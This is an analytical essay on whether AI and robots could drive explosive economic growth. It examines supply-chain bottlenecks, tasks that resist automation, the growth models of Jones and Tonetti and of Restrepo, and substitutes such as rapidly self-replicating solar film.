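Cost is another obstacle. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts the parts for one humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000, so part prices would have to fall to reach Binder's figure of $30,000 for a finished body. McKinsey also describes a deadlock in which suppliers won't build large production lines while demand is low, and demand stays low because small production runs are expensive. Demand for robots that could do most manual jobs would break that deadlock quickly.

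### Machine tools

Making many more reducers would require many more gear-cutting and grinding machines. China, Germany and Japan make more than half of the world's machine tools. The industry's payback time is only about a month. American toolmakers doubled their deliveries roughly once a year before and during the Second World War, while training tens of thousands of new workers, and an automated industry should be able to grow at least that fast.

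However, robots and machine tools use some of the same parts. Ball screws, for example, turn a motor's rotation into precise straight movement in both. In the table above, robots get the entire supply of ball screws, which would leave none for the machines that make reducers. Firms can ease a shortage by running old machines longer or converting car plants. Denain and Rivière expect conversion to take six to ten months in the United States. But a general-purpose lathe can't replace a precision gear grinder.

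### Which shortages would cost the most time

The delays below are rough judgements based on this evidence. They are additions to the four years or so that power output takes to double in Binder's model, for a boom that begins without special preparation:

| Input | Likely delay to the first doubling | Own row in the 71-sector table? |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines, transformers and power lines | 1 to 3 years | No, only the utilities that use them |
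| Advanced chips and memory | Under a year, or several years if robots need ten times the computing | No |
| Machine tools | Up to a year | No |
| Robot parts | Up to a year | No |
| Copper and other metals | Some months | Only as part of all mining except oil and gas |
| Oil and gas | None, but slower growth after two or three doublings | Yes |

Power equipment would run short first because every new factory needs electricity, and the equipment's makers plan to expand slowly and may have to wait for their own suppliers to expand. Solar panels could keep the delay near the lower end of its range if enough transformers were available. Machine tools rank above robot parts because people can do the work of missing robots but can't replace missing grinding machines.

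The delays would largely overlap. If power stations arrive two years late, a robot factory that opens one year late adds no further delay. Delays would add up only where one industry has to wait for another, as when turbine makers wait for castings, the foundries wait for machine tools, and the toolmakers wait for ball screws.

The 71-sector table is best at showing the shortages that would come last. It has a separate row for oil and gas extraction, so Binder could measure how depletion affects growth. But it groups turbines and machine tools with other machinery, and chips with other electronics. The detailed US table separates turbines, transformers, machine tools, semiconductors and gears, so these five are good candidates for their own rows in the transition model. Even then, a robot's reducers would share a row with industrial gearboxes, and the most advanced processors with the cheap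 chips that control car windows.

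## What if some tasks cannot be automated?

Building more factories can eventually end a shortage of turbines or gearboxes, but not a shortage of workers. Binder's growth rates are based on the assumption that machines can do every task in production. If people had to keep doing some of those tasks, labour could again limit output. How soon that happened would depend on how well other work could substitute for those tasks and how many people could switch to doing them.

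### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

Economists call a task a weak link if doing the other tasks better can't make up for doing that one badly. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces the idea's best-known version, the O-ring theory, to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because of a defective gasket. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives radiologists as a milder example. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. Their number and pay have both risen since then, because their job involves more than reading scans.

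A task that machines can't do also tends to take a growing share of spending. A haircut takes a barber about as long as it did in 1950, while a factory worker produces far more per hour. Barbers' pay has to rise roughly in line with factory pay, or few people would become barbers, so haircuts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If customers still want nearly as many haircuts, they spend a larger share of their money on a service whose productivity hardly grows, and average growth slows. The economist William Baumol described this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s.

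Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. In their model, growth can explode if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the search for new ideas. If automation is less complete, the sectors that are hardest to improve limit growth, according to the summary of their result in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026).

### The ceiling on output

Suppose that tasks accounting for 5 percent of all costs stay with people, and that the amount of labour on them, L, never changes. Machines do everything else, in an amount K. Both start at 1. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, output is

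Y = 1/(0.95/K + 0.05/L)

When machines do ten times as much, output rises to 6.9 times its original level, and the share of spending that goes to people's tasks rises from 5 to 34 percent. When machines do a hundred times as much, output reaches only 16.8 times the original, and that share reaches 84 percent. Output can never exceed 20 times its original level (1/0.05), however much the machines do.

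Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the ceiling for any elasticity σ below one. With h for the share of costs that stays with people, it is

ceiling = (1/h)^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity of substitution | 20 percent of costs stay with people | 5 percent | 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 times today's output | 2.7 times | 4.6 times |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 3.6 times | 7.2 times |
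| 0.5 | 5 times | 20 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 125 times | 8,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.25, automating nearly all of the remaining work, so that its share of costs falls from 20 percent to 1 percent, less than triples the ceiling. This is why Jones concludes that machines must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth can accelerate. At 0.75, the ceiling is so high that other limits would matter long before it did.

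Jones and Tonetti use the formula to show how little partial automation might achieve. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI made all the work now done by software infinitely productive, GDP would rise by only about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the work people do at computers makes up a third of GDP. Making all of that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by half at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than a fifth at 0.3.

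These calculations hold everything else fixed, including the number of people who do the remaining work. But if AI took over all office work, millions of office workers would be free to do other work.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Jones and Tonetti also built a full model of future growth and fitted it to the history of American automation. In the model, machines take over each task once they can do it more cheaply than people. To measure the pace of automation, the economists had ChatGPT list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each of several industries, then estimate how far firms had automated each task in different years. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took on 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

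Combining these estimates with official statistics, Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Automation therefore raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would have been lost, even if machines had improved just as fast at the tasks they already did.

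Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT to measure automation a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They label the paper preliminary, and its estimates have changed. The February abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), put the gap at 5 points or more, while the March version puts it at 3 or more across all the industries they studied.

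The paper has better evidence for a low elasticity between tasks, which it sets at 0.3. Most studies find an elasticity between capital and labour of 0.3 to 0.7, and in the paper's model the elasticity between tasks must be lower than that. The paper also cites computers as evidence. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. We would expect this if cheap computing can't replace the other things a business needs.

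The share of income going to all capital nevertheless rose from 35 percent in 1950 to 42 percent in 2023, because machines took over more tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds in a theoretical model that the effect of automating more tasks can outweigh the Baumol effect even when tasks complement one another.

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Automation raises output, part of which pays for research, which improves machines and leads to more automation. They run the model once with machines improving as they have across private business, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry:

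| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement minus people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do everything | growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | income becomes infinite before 2060 |
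| If 3 percent of tasks always need people | growth eventually falls to a low rate | growth eventually falls to a low rate |

In the private-business case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant.

Growth speeds up slowly because people start with 19 percent of tasks and lose them gradually. At 1.7 percent a year, halving that share takes 40 years. The feedback loop shortens this time, but how much depends on its strength, which Jones and Tonetti summarise in one number:

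Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth rate

With people improving by 0.5 percent a year and growth of 3 percent, Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1, in the private-business case and (0.5 + 1.43 × 4)/3, or about 2, in the computer case. If Φ is above 1, each round of progress leads to a larger one and growth explodes. The more exact value for private business is 0.95, so growth would eventually settle at 19 percent a year, but the economy would take many decades to get near that rate.

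Some of the slowness in Jones and Tonetti's model comes from its fixed investment rate, not from weak links. Investment is always 20 percent of output, and capital starts at 2.5 times yearly output and wears out at 5 percent a year. With these figures, the equation g = s/v − d gives growth of 3 percent a year even if machines could do every task. Binder's much higher rates depend on people reinvesting most of what the economy makes. Jones and Tonetti rule that out by assumption, so explosive growth in their model has to come from better machines.

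A more common objection is that the history of automation is a poor guide to AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously economists take weak links. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) argues that earlier machines each did one job, whereas AI systems can now apply what they learn from one task to another. General-purpose robots could then take over many tasks at once, and the elasticity would stop mattering once no weak link depended on human labour. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest case of a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper.

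*Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. This is a good reason not to treat growth of 1.7 percent a year, or even 4, as a limit. Bayesian Investor expects machines to surpass people at every task that growth needs by about 2030, but the evidence for that date comes mostly from tests of cognitive work. Figure's humanoid robots still fail at household chores almost half the time.

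### Work that growth does not need

Every task is essential in Jones and Tonetti's model, but *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) also allows for nonessential work. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. He calls work supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay limited. His suggested bottlenecks include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, customer support and, perhaps, academic economics.

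Restrepo concludes that machines will eventually do all bottleneck work, though people may keep some supplementary work. If only people did a bottleneck task, the economy would produce more and more of everything else but a fixed amount of that one thing, until it was worth using almost any amount of computing to automate the task. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output grows as fast as the supply of computing, which he defines to include, where necessary, the energy that computers use to do physical work.

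Restrepo's argument depends on the premise that AI can do every task at some finite cost. He applies this even to therapy, where he thinks enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch. If machines could not do some bottleneck task at any price, the ceiling would return. His result therefore answers only the objection that some tasks will be too expensive to automate, not that some will be impossible.

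Restrepo's distinction is still useful because it shows that the number of tasks left to people is a poor guide to growth. An economy could keep human waiters, judges and potters permanently without growing any more slowly, while one unautomated step in making electricity could hold back the whole economy. Restrepo admits that nobody can yet say which tasks would limit growth and which would not, since that depends partly on what people will want in the future.

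### Moving people to the remaining tasks

The ceilings in the table assume a fixed number of people on the remaining tasks. Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks can join them. If people still have to do one task in twenty, he argues, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, and by then someone will probably have automated the last tasks. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, which would take roughly six to nine years on his transition paths without construction lags.

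The ceiling formula supports Binder. Suppose, for simplicity, that people do all the work today and machines take over 95 percent of it. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, twenty times as many people work on them, and the ceiling is twenty times as high as if nobody had moved. With fixed recipes, that puts the ceiling at 20 times today's output, which is Binder's figure. At an elasticity of 0.25, it is 54 times today's output, because additional machines can make up for some of the missing labour.

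The result changes if only some of the freed workers can switch:

| Share of freed workers who switch | Ceiling with fixed recipes | Ceiling at elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times today's output | 2.7 times |
| 10 percent | 2.9 times | 7.9 times |
| 25 percent | 5.8 times | 16 times |
| All | 20 times | 54 times |

With fixed recipes, one freed worker in ten is enough for the first doubling and about half of the second, so Binder's reply is strong for the early years even if most people never switch. It is weaker if the remaining tasks need skills that take years to learn. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *The economy is a graph not a pipeline* objected that an airline pilot can't retrain as a paediatrician in a day. Jones and Tonetti, like Binder, treat workers as interchangeable, whereas Restrepo's model allows for anything from a single skill that fits every job to skills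 that each fit only one.

Suppose a trade takes four years to learn and each experienced worker can train one apprentice at a time. The number of workers can then double every four years. That is just fast enough for the first doubling of the power supply in Binder's model, but too slow for the second, which takes only about two years. Toolmakers more than doubled their workforce in two years around 1940, and the AI instruction that Davidson and Hadshar describe could let one expert supervise many beginners. But instruction over a phone can't give an apprentice welder the manual skill that comes from practice.

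People may also hesitate to retrain. Restrepo shows that workers whose skills machines can't yet replace may earn a large wage premium, and that their pay drops once machines can do the last of their tasks. The premium would attract apprentices, but people might not start a four-year apprenticeship if they expected the premium to end soon after it.

Location is a smaller obstacle. Displaced office workers live mostly in and around cities, while mines, power lines and many new factories would be elsewhere, so the workers would have to move or commute long distances. Some could work by remote control instead. Binder points out that operators have handled radioactive material this way since the late 1940s, and that people have since used remote-controlled machines for underwater construction and surgery. Remote control only helps if the robot is physically capable of the task, in which case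 someone in another country could take over the parts that need better judgement.

### Work outside the loop

A more radical reply is that much of the work left to people won't affect industrial growth. Binder writes that doctors, lawyers and babysitters are irrelevant to how fast a machine economy can expand. He accepts that human services will become expensive relative to manufactured goods, as Baumol's theory predicts, but a steelworks can run without them. Real GDP might then grow slowly while the number of factories grew rapidly.

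*The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, whose author has worked as a manufacturing engineer, makes the same case in more detail. It disputes the claim that automating a share X of the economy can raise output by a factor of at most 1/(1 − X), which is the ceiling formula at an elasticity of 0.5. That limit assumes every sector has to grow in proportion, but factories can produce ten times as much without ten times as many lawsuits or ten times as much corn. A group of industries can grow on its own if its members supply almost everything the group needs. The essay's hypothetical example is a group of automated mines and factories that make their own machines and buy only a few things from outside, such as chips and rare earths.

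One reader objected that such a group is hard to separate from the rest of the economy because nearly every product depends on steel, concrete or copper wire within three steps. On this view, the group would have to be at least as large as the economy of a big country. The engineer agreed that it would be very large, but expected it to be much smaller than all of today's manufacturing, most of which serves consumers. The objection shows that the loop in which machines make machines needs many industries, but not that it needs hospitals or schools.

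Even so, the loop contains much work that may be hard to automate. Construction makes up almost a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building as an example of a task that people are likely to keep doing for decades. New factories are easier to wire than old houses, but they still need someone to fit cables into awkward spaces. According to the engineer, factories also still need people to assemble wiring harnesses, the bundles of cable inside cars and appliances, because robots handle soft, flexible things badly.

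Binder's claim about lawyers also fits poorly with his own method. In the 2017 tables, manufacturers buy legal services, so his calculation counts those services as an input to machinery. A robot economy would probably need far fewer lawyers per factory, but someone would still have to handle contracts and permits. If the law required a person to approve each new plant, approvals would be part of the loop however capable AI became.

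Babysitters also matter more in the early years than later. While people still do most of the physical work, an electrician who can't find childcare stays at home, which delays the opening of a power station. Services that keep people at work are therefore part of the loop until the loop can run without those people.

### How to find the tasks inside the loop

Researchers could start by listing the occupations in the industries that make up Binder's fastest-growing mix, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' counts of workers by industry and occupation. They could then use Jones and Tonetti's task lists to identify which parts of each job machines can do, though engineers on the factory floor should check ChatGPT's answers. The remaining tasks would only be possible bottlenecks, because firms employ many people whose work a robot factory wouldn't need.

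Records from highly automated factories could provide better evidence of which tasks still limit output. They should include each time a person had to step in, what the person did and how long production stopped. A factory that runs unattended for a week but needs a specialist every eighth day still depends on that specialist. The records should also cover suppliers, since a factory can look fully automated while buying hand-made wiring harnesses from another firm.

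Strikes and sudden staff shortages can also show whether a task is inside the loop. If a few hundred crane operators stop work and half an industry's output stops within a week, their task is inside it, at least over that period. But as with the missing Japanese parts in 2011, the loss after a week is a poor guide to what firms could do in a year. Researchers would also have to check whether firms found other workers or redesigned the product so that nobody had to do the task.

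Pay could also help identify bottlenecks, since Restrepo's definition implies that a bottleneck task becomes ever more valuable if its supply stays fixed. But barbers' pay rises too as the economy gets richer and households bid up the price of haircuts, and this doesn't stop factories from multiplying. It therefore matters who is bidding up the wages. If machine builders and power companies are doing so for electricians, electricians are probably holding back the expansion.

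### Why labour shares do not reveal them

A sector's labour share, the part of its output that goes to wages, is the easiest figure to find in official tables, but it doesn't show which tasks can't be automated. Suppose two industries each spend 30 percent of their revenue on wages. Robots can do every job in the first, and every job in the second except calibration, which accounts for 0.1 percent of revenue in wages. The labour shares are identical, but the second industry can't grow without more calibrators if nothing can replace their work. After automation, its labour share would be 0.1 percent, so it would look almost completely automated.

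A small task has the advantage of needing few people. If any worker could learn calibration quickly, the industry could hire hundreds of times as many calibrators from among its former staff. But if the job takes ten years to learn, the industry might be unable to double their number in time. The labour share doesn't measure how long the training takes or how many people have completed it.

Averages also hide tasks that many industries share. Electricians work in construction, power stations, mines and factories, but their pay is counted only as part of each sector's total wages. *The AI Industrial Explosion* converts those wages into spending on robots and computing, distinguishing only physical work from other work. If its fixed recipes included even one task that every industry needed and only people could do, the maximum growth rate would be zero in the long run, because the supply of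 people is fixed. The economy could still double several times before growth stopped, and the number of doublings would depend on how many people could learn the task.

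## Could new production methods remove the bottlenecks?

Binder calculates nearly all of the growth rates by assuming that industry keeps its 2017 production methods but replaces workers with robots and computers. If turbines or copper ran short, producers would look for other methods. Some are already used in today's best plants or were used in factories in earlier decades, while others would have to come from research.

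### Four changes that need no invention

The third part of Binder's series estimates how fast the economy could grow using only methods that industry uses or has used. It starts from a growth rate of 0.68 per year, which assumes that plants run around the clock, pay for robots and computing, and are built at the fastest speed on record without waiting for permits.

The most certain gain comes from leaving out whatever exists only for people, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. This raises the growth rate by 29 percent, to 0.88. Offices account for the largest savings, and a robot economy clearly wouldn't need them. Without construction lags, the same change would raise growth by 46 percent, from 0.79 to 1.15. Lags reduce growth more the faster an economy grows, so every improvement in recipes adds less growth than it would without them.

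AI could also run every plant as well as the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant in the top tenth produces roughly 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder attributes only a third of that gap to things AI could copy, such as management, and the rest to location, pricing and measurement error. He assumes half of the gain saves labour, which is already cheap. The remaining gain reduces the use of every input by about 6 percent, so the effect on growth is modest.

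Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could add more to growth. Suppose one machine costs $100 and lasts 20 years, while another does the same work but costs $70 and lasts five. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the durable machine has to earn about $8 a year to cover its cost, and the cheap one $16. At 70 percent, which is closer to what capital would earn in a robot economy, the durable machine has to earn $70 a year and the cheap one only $50. Binder calculates that redesigning all capital this way could add up to about 0.17 to the growth rate, half of it from lighter buildings. But the limits on how far each type of equipment can be cheapened are estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements.

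The last change is to use more labour, supplied by robots and computers, and less of other machinery. This labour would cost about 8 percent of today's wages, so firms would use more of it with each machine. In Binder's calculation, half of all industries cut their other capital by more than half, and half of them more than double their robots and computers. He warns against taking these results too seriously, because the evidence on how firms trade labour for capital comes from small changes in wages, not a fall of 92 percent.

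| Recipes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipes with construction lags | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Nothing built or bought only for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| All four changes | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| All four, with equipment as cheap as Claude's limits allow | 1.41 | 6 months |

These gains would do little for the goods that run short first. A power line has to be thick enough for its current and a foundation strong enough for its load, so Binder finds that shortening the life of power equipment would barely reduce its cost. Labour-intensive methods also need more robots when robots are scarce, although former office workers could do some of the work.

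### Recipes from earlier decades

The maximum growth rate implied by US input-output tables, if labour is free, has more than halved since 1947, the earliest year they cover. Over that period manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per ton of steel. If labour costs almost nothing, a mill with many workers and little machinery becomes the better choice again.

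Binder therefore lets the economy choose among production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He treats each year as an island that can trade only comparable goods with the others, and only 97 of the 398 sectors produce such goods. So a 1972 aluminium smelter has to use 1972 construction and legal services. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers.

Growth reaches 1.12 per year if the islands trade only goods that can be compared in physical units without adjustment, such as tons or kilowatt-hours, and nothing is built only for people. With all 97 goods, better management and shorter-lived capital, it reaches 1.69 to 1.84. Taking everything together, Binder's central range is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

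The island rule sensibly addresses a problem Hamburger and colleagues had in 1966, when they combined recipes from different years even though goods and industries had changed. It stops the calculation from pairing a 1947 furnace with 2017 materials that would not suit it. But three problems remain.

Choosing whichever of the five recipes appears to need the least capital also selects for errors. Suppose a product needed the same capital in all five years, but each estimate is off by about 10 percent in a random direction. The lowest estimate will then be about 12 percent below the true figure, with no real gain. The 1947 figures are especially prone to this problem because Binder had to use 1963 data to fill in the makeup of their capital.

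Binder also applies the 2017 figures for spare capacity to every year. If factories in 1947 already ran closer to their limits, that is partly why they needed little capital, and the calculation counts the gain from longer hours twice.

Old recipes also require the right equipment. Manufacturers no longer make most of the machines used in 1947, so toolmakers would first have to produce them using scarce machine tools. The range of 1 to 2 is therefore a fair estimate of where growth could end up, but the older recipes that support its upper half would contribute little in the first few years. Binder also leaves out an advantage of these recipes, which is that a real firm could copy one old process without copying the whole economy around it.

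### Experience curves

Producers also find better methods as they produce more. Theodore Wright observed in 1936 that the cost of a given aeroplane at a given factory fell by about 20 percent each time the total number ever built doubled, as the complexity scientist Doyne Farmer recounts in Volts' *Learning curves will lead to extremely cheap clean energy*. Economists call this an experience curve. At Wright's rate, cost halves after about three doublings.

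Davidson and Hadshar use such curves to estimate how quickly a robot economy would speed up. If machines become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. They found no trustworthy figures for robots, so they collected estimates for other industries:

| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve cost |
|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
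| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

The last three rows measure growth in research spending instead of units produced, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

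If cost halves every n doublings, the growth rate becomes

g = g₀ × Q^(1/n)

where g₀ is the rate at the start and Q is output as a multiple of its starting level. Growth no longer stays constant but rises with every doubling. For an economy that would otherwise double once a year, this gives the following times in years:

| Doublings needed to halve cost | First doubling | Second doubling | Ten doublings in all |
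|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Learning hardly changes the first doubling, but it more than halves the time for ten if cost halves every three.

The formula requires all capital to become cheaper, including power stations and steelworks. Cheaper robots alone would add little to growth, since even free robots and computing would raise Binder's growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85.

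Experience would at first lower costs least in the industries that matter most here, because they have already produced so much. Going from 16,000 humanoids to 20 million takes about ten doublings, which at Wright's rate would cut their cost by about nine-tenths. By contrast, an old industry that has grown by 3 percent a year has already produced the equivalent of about 33 years of current production. If it doubles its yearly output over four years, it adds only about six years' worth at the starting rate, and its costs fall by about 5 percent.

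The same problem affects Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of how fast growth could eventually become. They calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10¹⁴ robots, a billion times as many as people have built so far. If cost halves every three doublings, the number of robots would eventually double within hours. But the factor is a billion mostly because there are so few robots today. The whole economy uses about 18 terawatts (trillions of watts), so it could grow only about 550-fold on the same amount of sunlight, or nine doublings. That would shorten a doubling time of one year to about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories or infrastructure whose costs fall more slowly with experience could hold growth back.

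### Research that feeds on itself

AI could also speed up deliberate research, and the resulting inventions could produce still better researchers. Whether this process accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Let r be the number of times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research on it doubles, and suppose the research workforce grows in proportion to performance. Each doubling of performance takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is 71 percent as long at r = 2, so progress accelerates, and twice as long at r = 0.5, so progress slows.

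Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, study feedback loops in a network of research fields. Fields that could not sustain acceleration alone may do so together. Suppose that a 10 percent advance in software allows a 5 percent advance in hardware before diminishing returns exhaust its effect. If that hardware advance then allows a 15 percent advance in software, each round is larger than the last. If it allows only 7.5 percent, the process dies out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that organisations can similarly accelerate one another by sharing improvements, even if none could accelerate alone.

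Nobody has yet measured these effects well enough to say whether the economy meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists as future work both estimating that condition, with economic feedback included, and extending its model to treat software, hardware and data research separately.

A robot boom could benefit from research even if the process doesn't meet that condition. If the total amount of research doubles every year because factories keep making more computers, a technology with r = 0.5 still improves by 41 percent a year, although its progress wouldn't be self-sustaining.

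Time is the greater obstacle because, once plenty of researchers are available, the length of a development cycle limits how fast improvements can build on each other, according to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Research also needs computing power for experiments, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training a leading AI model takes about three months and expects chip production to have the longest lag. The lag for an improved furnace or mine is closer to that of chip production than that of software, because someone has to build it before anyone can learn from it.

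### Solar power that copies itself in weeks

The fourth part of Binder's series details what engineers could do about power, the sector with the longest payback time. A solar plant built with current technology takes about a year and a half to produce the energy used to make it, largely because it has to last for decades. In an economy that doubles every few months, a plant that lasted one year would be enough.

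Binder's design replaces the glass panel with a thin plastic film that robots unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. Inside it are two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very well, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre weighs 100 grams and takes 4.1 million joules to make. In a sunny place it would deliver 40 watts, averaged over day and night, so it would repay that energy in 102,000 seconds, or 1.2 days. The rest of the system adds more:

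| What the system includes | Energy payback time |
|---|---|
| Film only | 1.2 days |
| With cables and converters | 1.7 days |
| With batteries for the night as well | 4.3 days |
| With a 1,000-kilometre power line as well | 10.4 days |

The smelters and factories that make all this also take energy to build. The faster the system grows, the younger they are on average, and the less output they have had to spread that energy over. For the complete system, with g as the growth rate per day, Binder's figures give

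1/g = 10.4 + 154g

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Construction lags raise the doubling time to 16 days. Even if materials spend up to 12 days in transport at every step, the doubling time stays below about a month in all the versions Binder tests.

Part of this result follows from physics. A perovskite layer half a thousandth of a millimetre thick absorbs about 99 percent of the light it can use, so a cell doesn't need a thicker one. Chemistry sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use less than about twice that minimum. If every process reached its minimum, the power system would generate the energy used to build it in about three days instead of 10. These facts make it credible that a power system could recover that energy far faster than today's solar plants do.

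This particular system is unproven. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have converted 28 percent of sunlight into electricity, but nobody makes these cells on a large scale. Binder assumes 25 percent for a whole panel. The film has to survive a year outdoors. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and letting it rust again, and one of their catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, compared with the 8,760 hours in a year. Film for 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's present power use, would also need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Binder thinks iodine could come from seawater and that a design without caesium should be possible.

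Claude also helped design the system, sized the lightest factory for each of its 36 production processes, and estimated how long each would take to build. An AI model can list materials and weights quickly, but it can miss a component that an engineer would discover at the first prototype. When Binder instead assumes that the factories need as much capital as today's industries, the doubling time rises only to 32 days. That is reassuring about the factories, but it doesn't test the film or the batteries.

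Even if everything worked, the economy would not double in weeks, because free energy would raise Binder's maximum growth rate only to about 1.5 per year. He expects mining and smelting to cause little trouble. He thinks it plausible that vehicles, robots and chips would cause more, because they need long supply chains and he can't work out their limits from basic physics, as he can for a solar panel. His own design depends on such products. To match the average US electricity supply of about 500 gigawatts, it would have to cover at least 12,500 square kilometres, roughly the land area of Connecticut. At one converter per hectare, that would take about 1.25 million converters, containing 50,000 tonnes of silicon switching devices.

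### How Britain escaped the limits of land

The Industrial Revolution is the best-known case of substitution removing a bottleneck for a whole economy. Before it, Britain depended on land for food, firewood and fodder for working animals. More people on the same land meant less for each person. Until about 1600, wages rose only when the population fell.

Coal changed this because a mine takes up very little land for the energy it yields. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimate that the population grew by about 45 percent between 1750 and 1800. In medieval times, that much growth would have lowered wages by more than a quarter, but wages held steady. Over the next 60 years, wages grew more than in the previous 200. Land rents stayed nearly flat, although they should have risen a lot if the economy had still needed land as much as before. Fernihough and O'Rourke (2020) found that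 being close to a coalfield helped European cities grow, but only after 1750.

The timing fits the spread of steam power well, though imported food also eased the pressure on land. According to *Abundant clean energy for all* (Turner, 2026), the world's primary energy use has grown more than 28-fold since 1800, an increase that firewood could not have supplied.

Britain thus got past a limit that had held for centuries, but slowly. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and wages did not start growing rapidly until nearly a century later. Engineers had to make the engines far more efficient, and the country had to dig mines and build canals. AI could greatly shorten the engineering, and robots could shorten the digging and building, but only once there were enough of them.

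### Would new methods arrive in time?

New methods are most likely to remove limits that are several doublings away. Oil would run short after two or three doublings, about six to eight years after the start in Binder's transition model. Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants already exist to replace it, and aluminium can already replace copper in many uses. Binder argues that AI would have transformed production long before minerals ran short, and he is probably right about these later limits.

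Power equipment runs short at the beginning, before AI researchers have had time to build and test much. Existing substitutes, such as ordinary solar panels and piston engines, can help at once. Dropping offices from new factory plans would also free builders and steel immediately. But film panels would first need a prototype, and proving that a film lasts a year outdoors takes a year unless engineers trust faster laboratory tests.

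A new technology also has to grow from almost nothing. If the first film factories supplied a thousandth of US electricity, the system would need ten doublings to match today's supply. That would take less than half a year at 16 days per doubling, or two and a half years at three months per doubling, which is still far faster than any power source has ever grown. If two years of development came before the slower growth, film panels would match today's supply after four and a half years. By then, Binder's model has already doubled that supply using methods from 2017.
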